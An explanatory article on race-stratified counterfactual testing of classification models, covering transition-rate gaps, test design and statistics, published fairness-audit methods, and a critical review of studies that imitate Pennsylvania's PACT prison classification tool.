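# Race-Stratified Counterfactual Testing of Classification Models: What Differing Transition Rates Can and Cannot Show

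## What does a race-stratified counterfactual test measure?

A race-stratified counterfactual test examines a program or scoring rule that sorts people into categories. The tester makes the same artificial change to everyone's record, runs the program again, and compares how often people of different races move to a different category. The test can be used in prisons, many of which set security levels by formula. The Pennsylvania Department of Corrections has used such a formula since 1991. According to *Analysis of the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool* (2021), it places people in one of five custody levels and so determines much of their life in prison.

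This example uses a simpler tool and invented numbers. The tool gives each prisoner points for factors such as the seriousness of the offence, past escapes and recent disciplinary reports, then adds them up. A total below 10 means low security, 10 to 19 means medium, and 20 or more means high. Each disciplinary report adds two points. A tester takes the records of 1,000 Black and 1,000 White prisoners, adds one report to every record and runs the tool again. A prisoner who had 9 points now has 11 and moves from low to medium. A prisoner who had 4 now has 6 and stays at low. In total, 300 Black prisoners and 200 White prisoners move up a level.

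The count does not yet show that the tool discriminates against Black prisoners. Explaining why requires defining some terms.

### Terms and notation

The tool is a classification model, which is a rule or trained program that uses a person's recorded features to place them in one of several categories. It might be a points table filled in by hand or a machine-learning system with thousands of parameters, and the test works the same way on either. A threshold is a score at which the model moves a person from one category to the next. The thresholds here are 10 and 20. The extra report is an input change, which is a deliberate, artificial change to one or more features in a person's record while the model stays the same. The technical literature usually calls this a perturbation. The transition rate is the share of a group whose category changes after an input change. The transition gap is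 the Black transition rate minus the White transition rate.

In symbols, let x be a person's record, c(x) the category the model gives it, and T(x) the record after the input change. Then for a racial group g:

R_g = the share of people in g for whom c(T(x)) differs from c(x)

transition gap = R_Black − R_White

In the example, R_Black is 0.30 and R_White is 0.20, so the gap is 0.10, or ten percentage points. A negative gap would mean that White prisoners changed level more often.

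The gap depends on the choice of T. Adding one report, adding two and removing one are different input changes, and the same tool applied to the same prisoners may give a different gap for each, possibly with the opposite sign. R_g counts category changes in either direction. With a points table, an extra report can only move prisoners up, but a trained model may well move some down, and a tester concerned about harm will want to count upward and downward moves separately. Prisoners already in high security cannot move up, so they count as unchanged however many points they gain.

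The result also depends on whether an audit counts category changes or measures score shifts. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports average score shifts by group. On one standard dataset, features linked to sex raised the advantaged group's scores by an average of 7.49 points and lowered the disadvantaged group's by 7.95, a gap of 15.44 points. In the prison example, the average shift is exactly two points for both races. An auditor who measured scores would correctly report no gap, while one who measured security levels would correctly report a gap of ten percentage points.

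### Three different questions about race

The race-stratified test in the example measures what happens within each race when some other input changes. The tester did not change anyone's race, recorded or actual, and used race only afterwards to sort the results into two groups. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* makes the same point about studies of what happens when journals hide authors' identities from reviewers, where the sensitive attribute is "merely a way to split the units into groups for analysis".

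In *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, Carey and Wu (2022) describe a ladder of causal questions taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, which can be read from data. The next is intervention, which involves changing something and observing the result. The highest is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a case that actually went differently. A race-stratified test intervenes on disciplinary reports but only measures an association with race. The tester can be confident that the added report moved 300 Black prisoners up a level, but the test doesn't show that their race had anything to do with it.

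A second kind of test, the race-substitution test, examines what happens when only the race field changes. The tester splits each record into race and everything else, z, and compares c(Black, z) with c(White, z). If the record has no race field, the tester can change a signal of race such as a name. *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2024) applied this test to police incident narratives. The researchers had a language model rewrite each of 100 narratives with every combination of five race descriptors and three sex descriptors, with "unknown" included in both sets. In separate runs, language models then classified the resulting 1,500 narratives for four kinds of vulnerability. If the rewriting changed nothing else, a consistent difference between the "Black" and "White" versions must come from the race descriptor. The same method works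 on human decision-makers. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of judges, included pairs of defendants who were identical except for race and name.

*Testing discrimination in practice* regards most experiments of this sort as tests of "blindness", that is, of whether a decision-maker directly uses the sensitive attribute. A race-blind model passes by construction, because it does not receive race as an input and so changing the race field cannot alter its output. It may still receive proxies, which are features that carry information about race because they are correlated with it. Several weak proxies can add up to a strong one, and *Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”* (2019) points out that an algorithm can in this way effectively use a demographic feature that its designers left out.

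The remaining question is what a person's record would have been had their race been different, which is a question about the world and much harder to answer. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) shows how this differs from race substitution, using an example about sex. A university grants tenure on the number of publications alone. Clara, a mother with 12 papers, is denied tenure. Mike also has 12 papers and is also denied, so if he is the right comparison, Clara has no complaint. But research on academic careers finds that motherhood reduces women's publications. Suppose this effect can be estimated, and adjusting for it brings Clara's 12 papers level with the 18 of Vincent, who got tenure. If Vincent is the right comparison, Clara's complaint looks sound. The university's rule and the facts about Clara are the same in both cases, but the first compares her with a man who has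 the same record and the second with a man who has the record she might have had.

Alvarez and Ruggieri argue that choosing between the two comparisons is a substantive decision, without claiming that either is wrong. Their point also applies to the prison. *Analysis of the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool* notes that there is reason to believe the disciplinary process is biased against Black prisoners. If so, a Black prisoner with three reports might have had only two had they been White and behaved the same way. A race-substitution test keeps all three reports and changes the race label. Answering the causal question requires working out how many reports to remove, which cannot be determined by rerunning the tool.

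The standard method for generating a counterfactual record, which Alvarez and Ruggieri set out, needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how race and other factors produce each feature in the record. The analyst uses the actual record to infer the person's unrecorded background factors, sets race to the other value, and works through the equations to get the new record. The new record is only as accurate as the equations. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that one must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world. This is a problem for any standard that relies on such comparisons, including the one Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017).

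### What "counterfactual" means here

All three questions are called "counterfactual", which is a good part of why people confuse them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives a general definition that covers all three. It defines a counterfactual query as one about how an output would have differed under an alternative intervention, given what was actually observed and with other outside factors fixed.

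A race-stratified test measures how a function's output would have differed with different inputs. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish the true features of a person or object from the inputs given to the algorithm. The two ordinarily match, but in a test the prisoner may have one disciplinary report while the tool receives two. The inputs cause the output in the sense that the program computes the output from them. According to Janzing and colleagues, this is the only causal knowledge needed, so the test does not depend on how disciplinary reports relate to offences, age or race outside the computer.

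That makes the result very certain but rather narrow. Anyone with access to the tool can check the claim "With one more report, this tool would have put this record in medium security." The claim would be true even if no real prisoner could have such a record.

"With one more report, this prisoner would have gone to medium security" assumes more than a statement about the tool's output does. It assumes that a real report would have changed only the field altered in the test. A prisoner reported for fighting may also lose a job or a place on a course, and if the tool counts those too, the score moves further than the test suggests. It also assumes that the prison would have followed the tool. In Pennsylvania, staff can override the score for discretionary or administrative reasons, so a prisoner's final security level may differ from the tool's output.

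Treating the model's response as evidence of what causes the outcome it was built to predict, such as misconduct in prison, requires further assumptions. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, illustrate the problem with drownings and ice cream sales. The two rise together, so raising the sales figure in the data raises the predicted number of drownings, although ice cream does not cause drowning. In the simplest case where they find that the causal reading holds, the data must faithfully reflect the underlying causal structure, the model must reproduce the probabilities in the data exactly, there must be no unobserved variables, and no input may be a consequence of the outcome. A feature then has a non-zero average effect on the model's prediction if and only if it is a direct cause of the outcome. Cheng and colleagues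 also prove weaker results for cases with some unobserved variables, but they rule out the causal reading if the outcome has a direct cause that is missing from the data and has neither a cause nor an effect among the recorded features. Prison files leave out a great deal, so anyone who reads a prison model causally would need a good argument that it meets these conditions.

### From a gap to a charge of discrimination

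Anyone who goes from "the groups respond differently" to "the model discriminates" is relying on more than one claim. There are four to keep apart:

1. The groups respond differently.
2. The model treats equal records differently.
3. Race causes the difference.
4. The difference is discrimination.

The groups respond differently if R_Black and R_White are unequal. Counting settles this for the records in hand, but a claim about future prisoners also has to allow for chance. Showing that the model treats equal records differently requires two records that match in everything except race and come out in different categories, and a race-stratified test is not designed to find such a pair. The claim that race causes the difference is about how people came to have the records they have, so the tester has to look outside the model for evidence.

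Whether the difference is discrimination depends on the standard used as well as the facts. US law has two main standards. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race. A tool that added points for being Black would be a clear example. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens one racial group more without sufficient justification, so an unequal burden alone is not enough.

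The four claims do not build on one another. Clara's university treated equal records equally, since it counted everyone's papers in the same way, yet there is a serious case that she was denied tenure because she was a mother. A prison tool that adds five points to every Black prisoner's total treats equal records differently. But if, after those points are added, one fifth of each group is within two points of the next threshold, an extra disciplinary report will move one fifth of each group across it, and the transition gap will be zero. The tool would pass the test, and *Testing discrimination in practice* cautions against treating a pass on any fairness test as proof that a system is fair.

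## How is such a test designed and run?

A race-stratified test takes little computing. Most of the work is deciding, before running the model, whose records to use, how to label race and what to change. Nearly all of these decisions can alter the size of the gap in transition rates between racial groups, and some can reverse its sign.

### The population

The tester first needs a set of records. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, distinguish between running software on every input it could accept and running it on a narrower set. For example, a bank that uses a program to approve loans could test it on every possible application or only on applications like those of its own customers. If the bank's older customers have higher incomes and savings, a program that uses only income and savings will approve them more often than younger ones, even though it ignores age. Galhotra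 and colleagues call a difference measured on a narrower set "apparent discrimination", because it depends on who is in the set.

A race-stratified test is about actual groups of people, so it always uses a narrower set, which the tester has to choose. A file of everyone in prison on 31 December contains proportionally more people with long sentences than a file of everyone admitted that year, since people with short sentences leave sooner. The two files will probably also differ in how many people are just below a threshold. The admissions file is better for a question about new arrivals. If the model learned from data, the tester should use records that weren't used to train it. Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, ran their audit only on the 30% of each dataset that they had held back.

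### The race variable

The tester then sorts people by race, usually relying on the agency's records. Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, checked such labels by linking court and prison records from states including Pennsylvania to census and Social Security data. They used the linked data to build a composite label for each person, based mostly on what people or their families had reported. Between 2000 and 2019, the agency's label disagreed with the composite for 17% of defendants and 10% of prison inmates.

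The most common mismatch was Hispanic in the composite and White in the agency's records, followed by Hispanic in the composite and Black in the agency's records. Courts labelled only 15–16% of Hispanic defendants as Hispanic, while prisons labelled 67% of Hispanic inmates correctly. Agencies also missed many Asian, Pacific Islander and Native American people, but their labels agreed with the composite for more than 94% of White people and more than 96% of Black people. Prison labels are better than court labels partly because prisons interview people on arrival and use race in decisions about housing and gang conflict. Courts tend to copy race from the police report, and their staff have little reason to correct it.

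A Black-White comparison is distorted mainly by people from other groups being recorded as Black or White, and less by Black and White people being recorded in the wrong group. In 2019, 8% of the inmates whom prisons recorded as White were Hispanic in the composite, as were 4% of those recorded as Black. Suppose the true transition rates are 30% for Black prisoners, 20% for White prisoners and 30% for Hispanic prisoners. The recorded White group then has a rate of 20.8%, the recorded Black group stays at 30%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 9.2. If Hispanic prisoners had a much lower transition rate than both other groups, the recorded gap could be larger than the true one. Finlay and colleagues suggest that existing estimates of racial disparities in criminal justice may be too low for similar reasons.

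An error of this size would not overturn a ten-point gap, but it could matter for a gap of one or two points, and a larger sample would not remove the error. Where the file records ethnicity, the tester can put Hispanic people in a separate group, but some prison systems, such as Ohio's, supplied no ethnicity data. The composite is also imperfect, because the researchers could not link many undocumented immigrants and some people change how they identify over time. It may also be the wrong label for some questions. If the worry is that officers write up Black prisoners more readily, the race the officer perceived may matter more than the race the prisoner would report.

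### The change

Next the tester chooses which feature to change, in which direction and by how much. The example in the previous section added one disciplinary report to every record. Increasing each prisoner's reports by 50% would be a different test. A prisoner with two reports would get one more and gain two points, a prisoner with six would get three more and gain six points, and a prisoner with none would gain nothing. If Black prisoners have more reports on average, the 50% increase adds more points to their totals, and part of any gap arises because the tester changed their records more.

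A fixed change avoids that problem, but one extra report is a big change for someone with no reports and a small one for someone with ten. Proportional changes also produce fractions. A 50% increase on one report gives 1.5, so the tester needs a rounding rule, and when most people have one or two reports, that rule may matter as much as the percentage. For a feature like age, a tester may prefer to shift everyone by one standard deviation. The tester should use the standard deviation for the whole population, because a separate one for each race would again change the two groups by different amounts.

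Adding a report and removing one affect different people. In the example, adding a report moves prisoners with 8, 9, 18 or 19 points up. Removing one moves prisoners with 10, 11, 20 or 21 points down, but only if they have a report to remove. The sign of the gap also means something different in each test. Black prisoners are worse off if adding a report moves more of them up, which makes the gap positive, or if removing one moves fewer of them down, which makes the gap negative.

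The tester can also change several features at once. Suppose a past escape adds two points. A prisoner with 6 points would stay in low security if the tester added either one report or one escape to his record, but would move to medium if the tester added both. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) developed measures for sets of inputs because a set can have a large effect when no single input does. But a joint change does not reveal which feature mattered, so it makes sense to run the single changes as well.

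### The changed records and the model

A short script can apply a fixed change to a whole file, but it has to keep each record consistent. If the file holds both the number of reports and the date of the latest one, adding a report means updating both. The script also needs limits to prevent values such as a negative number of reports. Kavouras and colleagues ruled out changes that lowered a person's age or education, or that replaced a known value with a missing one.

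Other methods search for a change instead of applying one. In *CERTIFAI*, Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019) start with random records that the model classifies differently from the person's own. They then mutate and recombine these records over many rounds, keeping the ones closest to the original. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) argues that closeness alone ignores other desirable properties, such as changing few features. In *CounteRGAN*, Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues (2021) train one neural network to propose changes and another to distinguish the results from real data, which pushes the first towards realistic records.

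These searches give each person a different change. They are useful for telling someone what would have led to another result, or for measuring how far people are from a threshold. They are less suitable for a race-stratified test, which needs the same change for everyone because a difference between the changes could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between the groups.

The tester then runs the model on both the original and the changed records. The security levels in the prisoners' files are not a substitute for running the original records, because staff may have overridden the model, and the comparison would then mix their decisions with the model's. Running the original records a second time takes little extra work and can reveal randomness in the model's output, which is common with language models. If any prisoner's category changes between the two runs, the tester has to run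 each record many times.

### Transition tables and denominators

The results fit in one transition table per race, which shows where people started and where they ended up. Here is one way the example could have come out, with both tables stacked together:

| Race and level before | Low after | Medium after | High after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, low | 220 | 180 | 0 | 400 |
| Black, medium | 0 | 280 | 120 | 400 |
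| Black, high | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| White, low | 480 | 120 | 0 | 600 |
| White, medium | 0 | 220 | 80 | 300 |
| White, high | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The gap is ten points when everyone is counted, but 25 points among those who began in low security. The right denominator depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how a general rise in disciplinary reports would affect all Black and White prisoners should count everyone, including those already in high security. Someone advising prisoners in low security should count only that group.

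Publishing the whole table lets readers calculate either figure. It also distinguishes moves up from moves down, and one-level moves from two-level moves, which a single transition rate does not.

### How certain is the gap?

Each person in the test is their own control, because the tester compares their record with a copy that differs only in what the tester changed. If the model is fixed and has no randomness, each individual result is exact. When the file contains everyone the claim is about, such as all prisoners on a given day, the gap in transition rates between racial groups is exact too, apart from errors in the data.

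For a claim about other prisoners, such as next year's, the people in the file are only a sample, and another sample would have had slightly different numbers of people near the thresholds. With n_Black and n_White people in the two groups, the standard error of the gap is approximately:

√( R_Black(1 − R_Black)/n_Black + R_White(1 − R_White)/n_White )

In the example, the standard error of the gap is 0.019. A 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 to 14 percentage points. With 100 people in each group instead of 1,000, the interval would run from about −2 to 22 points, and the tester could not rule out a gap of zero.

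The bootstrap produces a similar interval by simulation. The tester draws 1,000 people at random from the 1,000 Black prisoners, putting each one back after drawing them, so some appear several times and others not at all. The tester does the same for the White prisoners, computes the gap, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps form the interval. The tester doesn't need to run the model again, because each person's original and changed categories stay together. If some people appear in the file several times, for instance because the prison reclassifies them every year, the tester should draw people rather than single records, or the interval will be too narrow.

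This procedure treats the model as fixed, which is fine when testing a prison's actual tool. But when the tool's workings are hidden, researchers sometimes have to use a rebuilt model trained to imitate it. A different training sample would have produced a somewhat different rebuilt model, with its own gap. To account for this, researchers would have to retrain the model on each bootstrap sample. Even that would not show how closely the rebuilt model matches the real tool.

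Testing many features also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a tester tries 20 features, none of which has a true gap, and calls a gap real whenever its 95% interval excludes zero. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of tests, so 20 features require 99.75% intervals. At that level, the interval for the gap in the example would be about 4 to 16 points, which still excludes zero.

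Bonferroni becomes very strict when there are hundreds of tests, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. For each feature, the tester computes a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal, and ranks the m features from the smallest p-value to the largest. The tester then finds the last feature whose p-value is no more than 5% × its rank ÷ m, and reports that feature and every feature ranked before it. This aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the reported gaps, on average. Either correction has to cover every feature, direction and size of change that the tester tried, including those left out of the final report.

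### Published methods

Computer scientists have published several related tests, mostly between 2016 and 2023. They differ in what they change and what they count.

Galhotra and colleagues built Themis, a race-substitution test that changes only a characteristic such as race and measures the share of inputs for which the output changes. They wanted an alternative to comparing approval rates, which can hide unequal treatment. For example, a loan program could approve a random 30% of applicants of one race and the 30% of applicants of another race who have the most savings, and the approval rates would be identical.

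Quantitative Input Influence, the method of Datta and colleagues, is closer to a race-stratified test because it can change any input and report the effect on one group. It replaces the input with a random draw from its distribution in the population. In their example, a moving company's hiring program approves 20% of women. Randomising gender doesn't change that share, but randomising weightlifting ability raises it by 20%, so weightlifting ability has more influence. The method can also measure how much the difference between two groups' approval rates shrinks when an input is randomised. Both measures count only net change, so if randomising an input caused 100 women to gain approval and another 100 to lose it, the measured influence would be zero, whereas a transition rate would count all 200.

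CERTIFAI measures a group's "burden", the average distance between each person's record and the nearest record that gets a different result. On a standard dataset for predicting income, Sharma and colleagues found a greater burden for Black people and for those in the "Other" category than for the remaining racial groups. Kavouras and colleagues show how such an average can mislead, using an invented example of ten employees seeking promotion. The burden is 2 for one race and 2.2 for the other, which suggests that the second race is worse off. But the higher average is due to one employee at a distance of 6. If only changes of up to 2 are realistic, 80% of the second race's employees can get promoted, compared with 60% of the first's.

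The remaining two methods count people who change category, as a race-stratified test does. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, change a person's whole record. They pair members of one group with similar members of another using optimal transport, a technique that makes the total distance between partners as small as possible. (In practice a neural network approximates the pairing.) If S is the first group, h the model and G(x) the counterpart of person x, the people whose results differ from their counterparts' form the "flipset":

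F(h, G) = { x in S : h(x) ≠ h(G(x)) }

The researchers tried this on Chicago police data with a model they had deliberately biased by making it rely on past drug arrests, which were correlated with race. Of the 3,683 Black people the model rated high risk, 1,290 had White counterparts it rated low risk. Of the 37,877 Black people it rated low risk, only 4 had White counterparts it rated high risk. The 1,290 are 35% of the high-risk group but only 3% of all the Black people in the data. When the researchers paired a distribution with itself, using a model designed to magnify errors, noise alone produced flipsets of about 3% in each direction. But those flips were nearly balanced, with 167 one way and 148 the other, so the imbalance between 1,290 and 4 is stronger evidence than the size of the flipset.

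This pairing does not need a causal model. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) later proved in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* that, under certain assumptions, the pairing gives the same counterfactual records as a causal model. Without those assumptions, someone's White counterpart is a statistically similar person, not the person they would have been if they were White.

Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups, or FACTS, is the nearest to a race-stratified test. It takes people with an unfavourable result, divides them into subgroups with shared features, applies the same change to everyone in a subgroup and compares the results by race or sex. For a change a and a group G, it calculates:

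eff(a, G) = (number of people in G for whom h(a(x)) = 1) ÷ (number of people in G)

Here 1 is the favourable result, so this "effectiveness" is a transition rate calculated only among people who started with the unfavourable result. In one test, Kavouras and colleagues used a model they had trained on COMPAS data, a widely studied set of records on US defendants. They took people charged with a misdemeanour who had one juvenile offence in the "other" category, and removed that offence. This gave 42.86% of the White people a favourable result. The rate for Black people was 15.1 percentage points lower, or about 28%.

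This large gap comes from a tiny subgroup. The published percentages fit 3 White people out of 7 and 5 Black people out of 18. Had one fewer White person moved, the rates would have been 29% and 28%. The paper includes a formula for how large a difference must be to count as unfair. For groups of 7 and 18 at the 5% level, the threshold is about 0.6, four times the observed difference. Yet on one of the paper's measures, this subgroup has an infinite unfairness score and ties for the worst in the dataset. That measure compares how large a change is needed to move at least 30% of each group, and only 28% of the Black group moved. The search also covered 995 overlapping subgroups drawn from only 745 people, so some would have shown large gaps by chance. FACTS is good at finding gaps to investigate, but a tester would need to confirm one like this on new records.

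| Method | What it changes | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Themis, by Galhotra and colleagues | Race or another chosen characteristic | Share of inputs whose output changes |
| Quantitative Input Influence, by Datta and colleagues | One or more inputs, at random | Net change in a group's rate, or in the difference between groups |
| CERTIFAI, by Sharma and colleagues | Whatever gives the nearest different result | Average distance, by group |
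| FlipTest, by Black and colleagues | The whole record, to that of a counterpart in another group | People whose result differs from their counterpart's |
| FACTS, by Kavouras and colleagues | The same features for everyone in a subgroup | Share who gain the favourable result, by group |
| Race-stratified test | The same features for everyone | Share who change category, by race |

The 2026 hiring audit described in the previous section compares average score shifts instead of transitions. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) turns two measures from FACTS into goals. The same share of each group should be able to reach the favourable result, and each group should have the same number of ways to reach it. The system learns to suggest changes that meet these goals, which may well be fairer to people seeking advice on how to get a loan. But it would be a poor source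 of changes for an audit. Because it picks changes that work equally well for both groups, a small gap may reflect that selection rather than how the model treats the two groups.

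## What did the Pennsylvania prison studies find, and do they describe the real tool?

Outside researchers had Pennsylvania prisoners' records but not the Department of Corrections' formula for setting security levels, so they trained models to imitate the formula and studied those. In one model, race helped predict who went to high security. This finding describes the Department's records, but it applies to the real formula only if the model works the same way, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

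### The tool

The Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool (PACT) has five custody levels: community corrections (level 1), minimum (2), medium (3), close (4) and maximum (5). *Prisoner Intake Systems* (Hardyman, Austin and Peyton, 2004) describes how the Department used it in the early 2000s. In a prisoner's first weeks, staff gathered court papers, test results and interview notes. The software added up points for a list of items and proposed a level. A counsellor checked the proposal, noted any reason to override it and sent a recommendation to the central office. The Department reclassified each prisoner at least once a year, using a somewhat different list of items, and also after events such as a major misconduct report.

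The level helps to determine where a prisoner lives, which programmes they can join and how freely they can move around. According to the Department's manual, quoted in *Analysis of the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool*, people at level 2 need only intermittent observation, while those at level 4 need "continuous direct and indirect supervision". *Analyzing a Carceral Algorithm used by the Pennsylvania Department of Corrections* (2021) describes how the level also affects a prisoner's likelihood of facing further discipline and their ability to complete required programmes, both of which feed into the algorithm used for parole. A high level at the start could therefore delay someone's release.

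The Department has kept the details of PACT secret. *Picarella v. Department of Corrections* (Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania, 2021) describes one attempt to get them. The Department released its reception and classification policy but withheld the section on PACT, citing the personal security and public safety exceptions in the state's open-records law. That left outsiders with a published list of inputs but not the current points or thresholds.

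### The simulation study

The researchers' data came from their 2018 request for variables related to parole decisions. Massaro, Mir and colleagues (2024) report in *Counterdata* that the Department supplied more than 1,200 variables on over 280,000 people, including custody levels, disciplinary records and mental health diagnoses.

Dhar, Massaro and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty in Criminal Justice Algorithms*, used these data to train an accurate imitation of PACT with a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. They checked its fairness across sex, age and race and identified the features that mattered most. They then studied how much the custody levels vary. Because the Department classifies the same people repeatedly, uncertainty in one year's result can carry over into the next, so they simulated the assignment of custody levels to examine this effect.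 They concluded from the simulations that tools like PACT have problems.

In his undergraduate thesis, *Algorithmic Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2022), Dhar calls this kind of method sensitivity analysis. He concludes that PACT fails the thesis's definitions of fairness for age, gender and race, and that it shows "a level of arbitrariness" inconsistent with the Department's claim that the tool is objective.

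Sensitivity to small changes is, by itself, weak evidence of arbitrariness. Any tool with thresholds, even one that everyone considers fair, will reclassify a prisoner who is one point short when something adds a point. Calling the variation arbitrary requires a standard for how much is too much, or evidence that the changes causing it should not matter. It also requires showing that the variation comes from PACT and not from the imitation.

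### The regression study

*Analysis of the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool* used a simpler kind of imitation, logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight. The researchers limited the analysis to people incarcerated in 2017 and left out level 1 because those people were on parole. Of the people with complete records for initial classification, 1,324 were at level 2, 4,741 at level 3, 7,699 at level 4 and 51 at level 5.

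The researchers built several models from these data and preferred the one that separates high security (levels 4 and 5) from low (levels 2 and 3). It classified 83% of cases correctly, whereas always guessing "high" would have been right for about 56% of the 13,815 people above. Its most important features were whether a person was female, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or Hispanic. The researchers report that Black prisoners were much more likely than others to be placed in high security.

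That last result appears to compare Black prisoners with White prisoners, though the researchers describe it as a comparison with everyone who is not Black. Their list of variables has a separate yes-or-no field for every racial group except White. If the model contained all of these fields, its weight for "Black" is the difference between Black prisoners and White prisoners who match them on the other variables. The researchers suggest that comparing with White prisoners would give an even higher figure, but in that case the figure they report already comes from that comparison.

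Race was less prominent in the other models. When the researchers separated maximum security from all other levels at initial classification, the top features were escapes, employment and being under 25. When they modelled all four levels at once, the top features were marital history and having escaped at least five times. For reclassification into high or low security, the top features were sex, being over 45, being widowed and being employed.

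These shifting rankings are a little suspicious. An additive tool gives an item the same points whichever threshold the prisoner is near, so a faithful imitation should rank the items similarly at each threshold. Some of the instability is surely due to having only 51 people at level 5, and reclassification uses different items. But the instability still suggests that the finding "race is among the most important features" depends partly on how the researchers set up the model.

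### What the odds ratios mean

The study reports the effect of each feature as an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

At initial classification, each extra point on a prisoner's "institutional adjustment" score, which rates their behaviour in custody, multiplied the odds of high security by 2.09. This multiplier is called an odds ratio. At reclassification, the odds ratio for each extra disciplinary report was 3.49.

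The study describes these odds ratios as making a person 2.09 or 3.49 "times more likely" to go to high security. This common reading of an odds ratio is wrong unless the outcome is rare. A prisoner with a 56% chance of high security, about the average in the data, has odds of 1.28. Multiplying those odds by 2.09 gives 2.67, or a probability of 73%, which is 1.3 times the original probability. For a prisoner who starts at 5%, the same odds ratio raises the probability to 9.9%, which is close to double.

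The same arithmetic applies to disciplinary reports, which have an odds ratio of 3.49. A prisoner with a 10% chance of high security would have a 28% chance after one more report and a 58% chance after two. We can't calculate a transition rate from the odds ratio without knowing each prisoner's starting probability.

The figure also cannot show whether the tool responds to disciplinary reports differently by race. The study lists no variable that combines race with reports, so its model multiplies everyone's odds by the same 3.49. If Black and White prisoners had different transition rates in this model after an extra report, it would be because they started at different distances from the threshold.

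### Is race an input to PACT?

Hardyman and colleagues list the items that PACT used at each stage, and race is not among them. Comparing their list with the regression study's variables shows how far the imitation's inputs differ from PACT's.

| Input | Use in PACT, according to Hardyman and colleagues | Counterpart in *Analysis of the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool* |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of current offence | Both stages | Score reconstructed from the criminal code |
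| Severity of criminal history | Both stages | Score reconstructed from the criminal code |
| Escape history | Both stages | Ever escaped; escaped at least five times |
| Age | Both stages | Under 25; over 45 |
| Institutional adjustment | Initial | The Department's score |
| Prior commitments | Initial | Number of commitments |
| Marital status and employment | Initial | Yes-or-no fields |
| Time to expected release | Initial | None |
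| Misconduct reports | Reclassification: number and severity over 18 months | Number since the last reclassification |
| History of institutional violence | Reclassification | No separate field |
| Programme, work and housing performance | Reclassification | None |
| Race | Not listed | Included |
| Sex | Not listed | Included |

The list dates from 2004, and the Department may have changed the tool by 2017. The list may also be incomplete, because it gives age, marital status and employment only as examples of "stability factors". Still, nothing in it suggests that PACT used race as an input, and it would be surprising if a tool that the Department promoted as objective and driven by behaviour did.

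The row for sex shows that, in the regression study, women's odds of being reclassified into high security were about a tenth of men's. If PACT did not use sex, this effect must have come from somewhere else, such as inputs the researchers didn't have. The effect of race could have arisen in the same way.

### How an imitation can acquire a race effect

Suppose a tool uses only time left to serve, and sends everyone with more than five years left to high security. Suppose also that 60% of Black prisoners and 40% of White prisoners have that long left. A rebuilt model that includes race but not time left to serve will estimate the odds of high security as 1.5 for Black prisoners and 0.67 for White prisoners, an odds ratio of 2.25. If race is its only input and it uses a 50% cut-off, it will put every Black prisoner in high security and every White prisoner in low. Substituting race would therefore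 change every result from the rebuilt model but none from the real tool.

A badly measured input can have a similar effect, because race may act as a proxy for the information the measurement loses. The data lacked scores for offence gravity and prior record, so the researchers reconstructed them from the state's criminal code. When they couldn't tell which score applied, they used the maximum. One kind of theft, for example, scores from 1 to 3 points depending on the amount stolen.

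The researchers found it striking that offence gravity, prior record and the number of prior commitments had little effect in any of their models. All three are listed as PACT inputs. The tool may give them few points, or the reconstruction may have made the first two too imprecise for the model to use. The second explanation fits prior commitments less well, because the researchers appear to have taken that count directly from the Department's data.

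The model's 83% accuracy supports the same conclusion. Two prisoners with the same inputs get the same points total, and so the same level. A model of the right form with complete, accurate inputs should therefore reproduce nearly every decision. This one got about one in six wrong, so either some inputs were missing or wrong, or the model had the wrong form.

### Which records the model learned from

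The researchers acknowledge that complete records may not be representative, and that any bias in who has complete records will carry over into the models. *Analyzing a Carceral Algorithm used by the Pennsylvania Department of Corrections* found errors and omissions throughout its data on 146,793 people.

Missing records can create an apparent race effect even when the tool treats both groups identically. Suppose it places half of 1,000 Black prisoners and half of 1,000 White prisoners in high security. Staff keep complete records for 75% of the White prisoners at each level. Among Black prisoners, they keep complete records for 90% of those in high security but only 60% of those in low security. The complete records then cover 450 Black prisoners in high security and 300 in low security, so 60% of the Black prisoners in the data are in high security, compared with 50% of the White prisoners.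 The missing records alone produce an odds ratio of 1.5.

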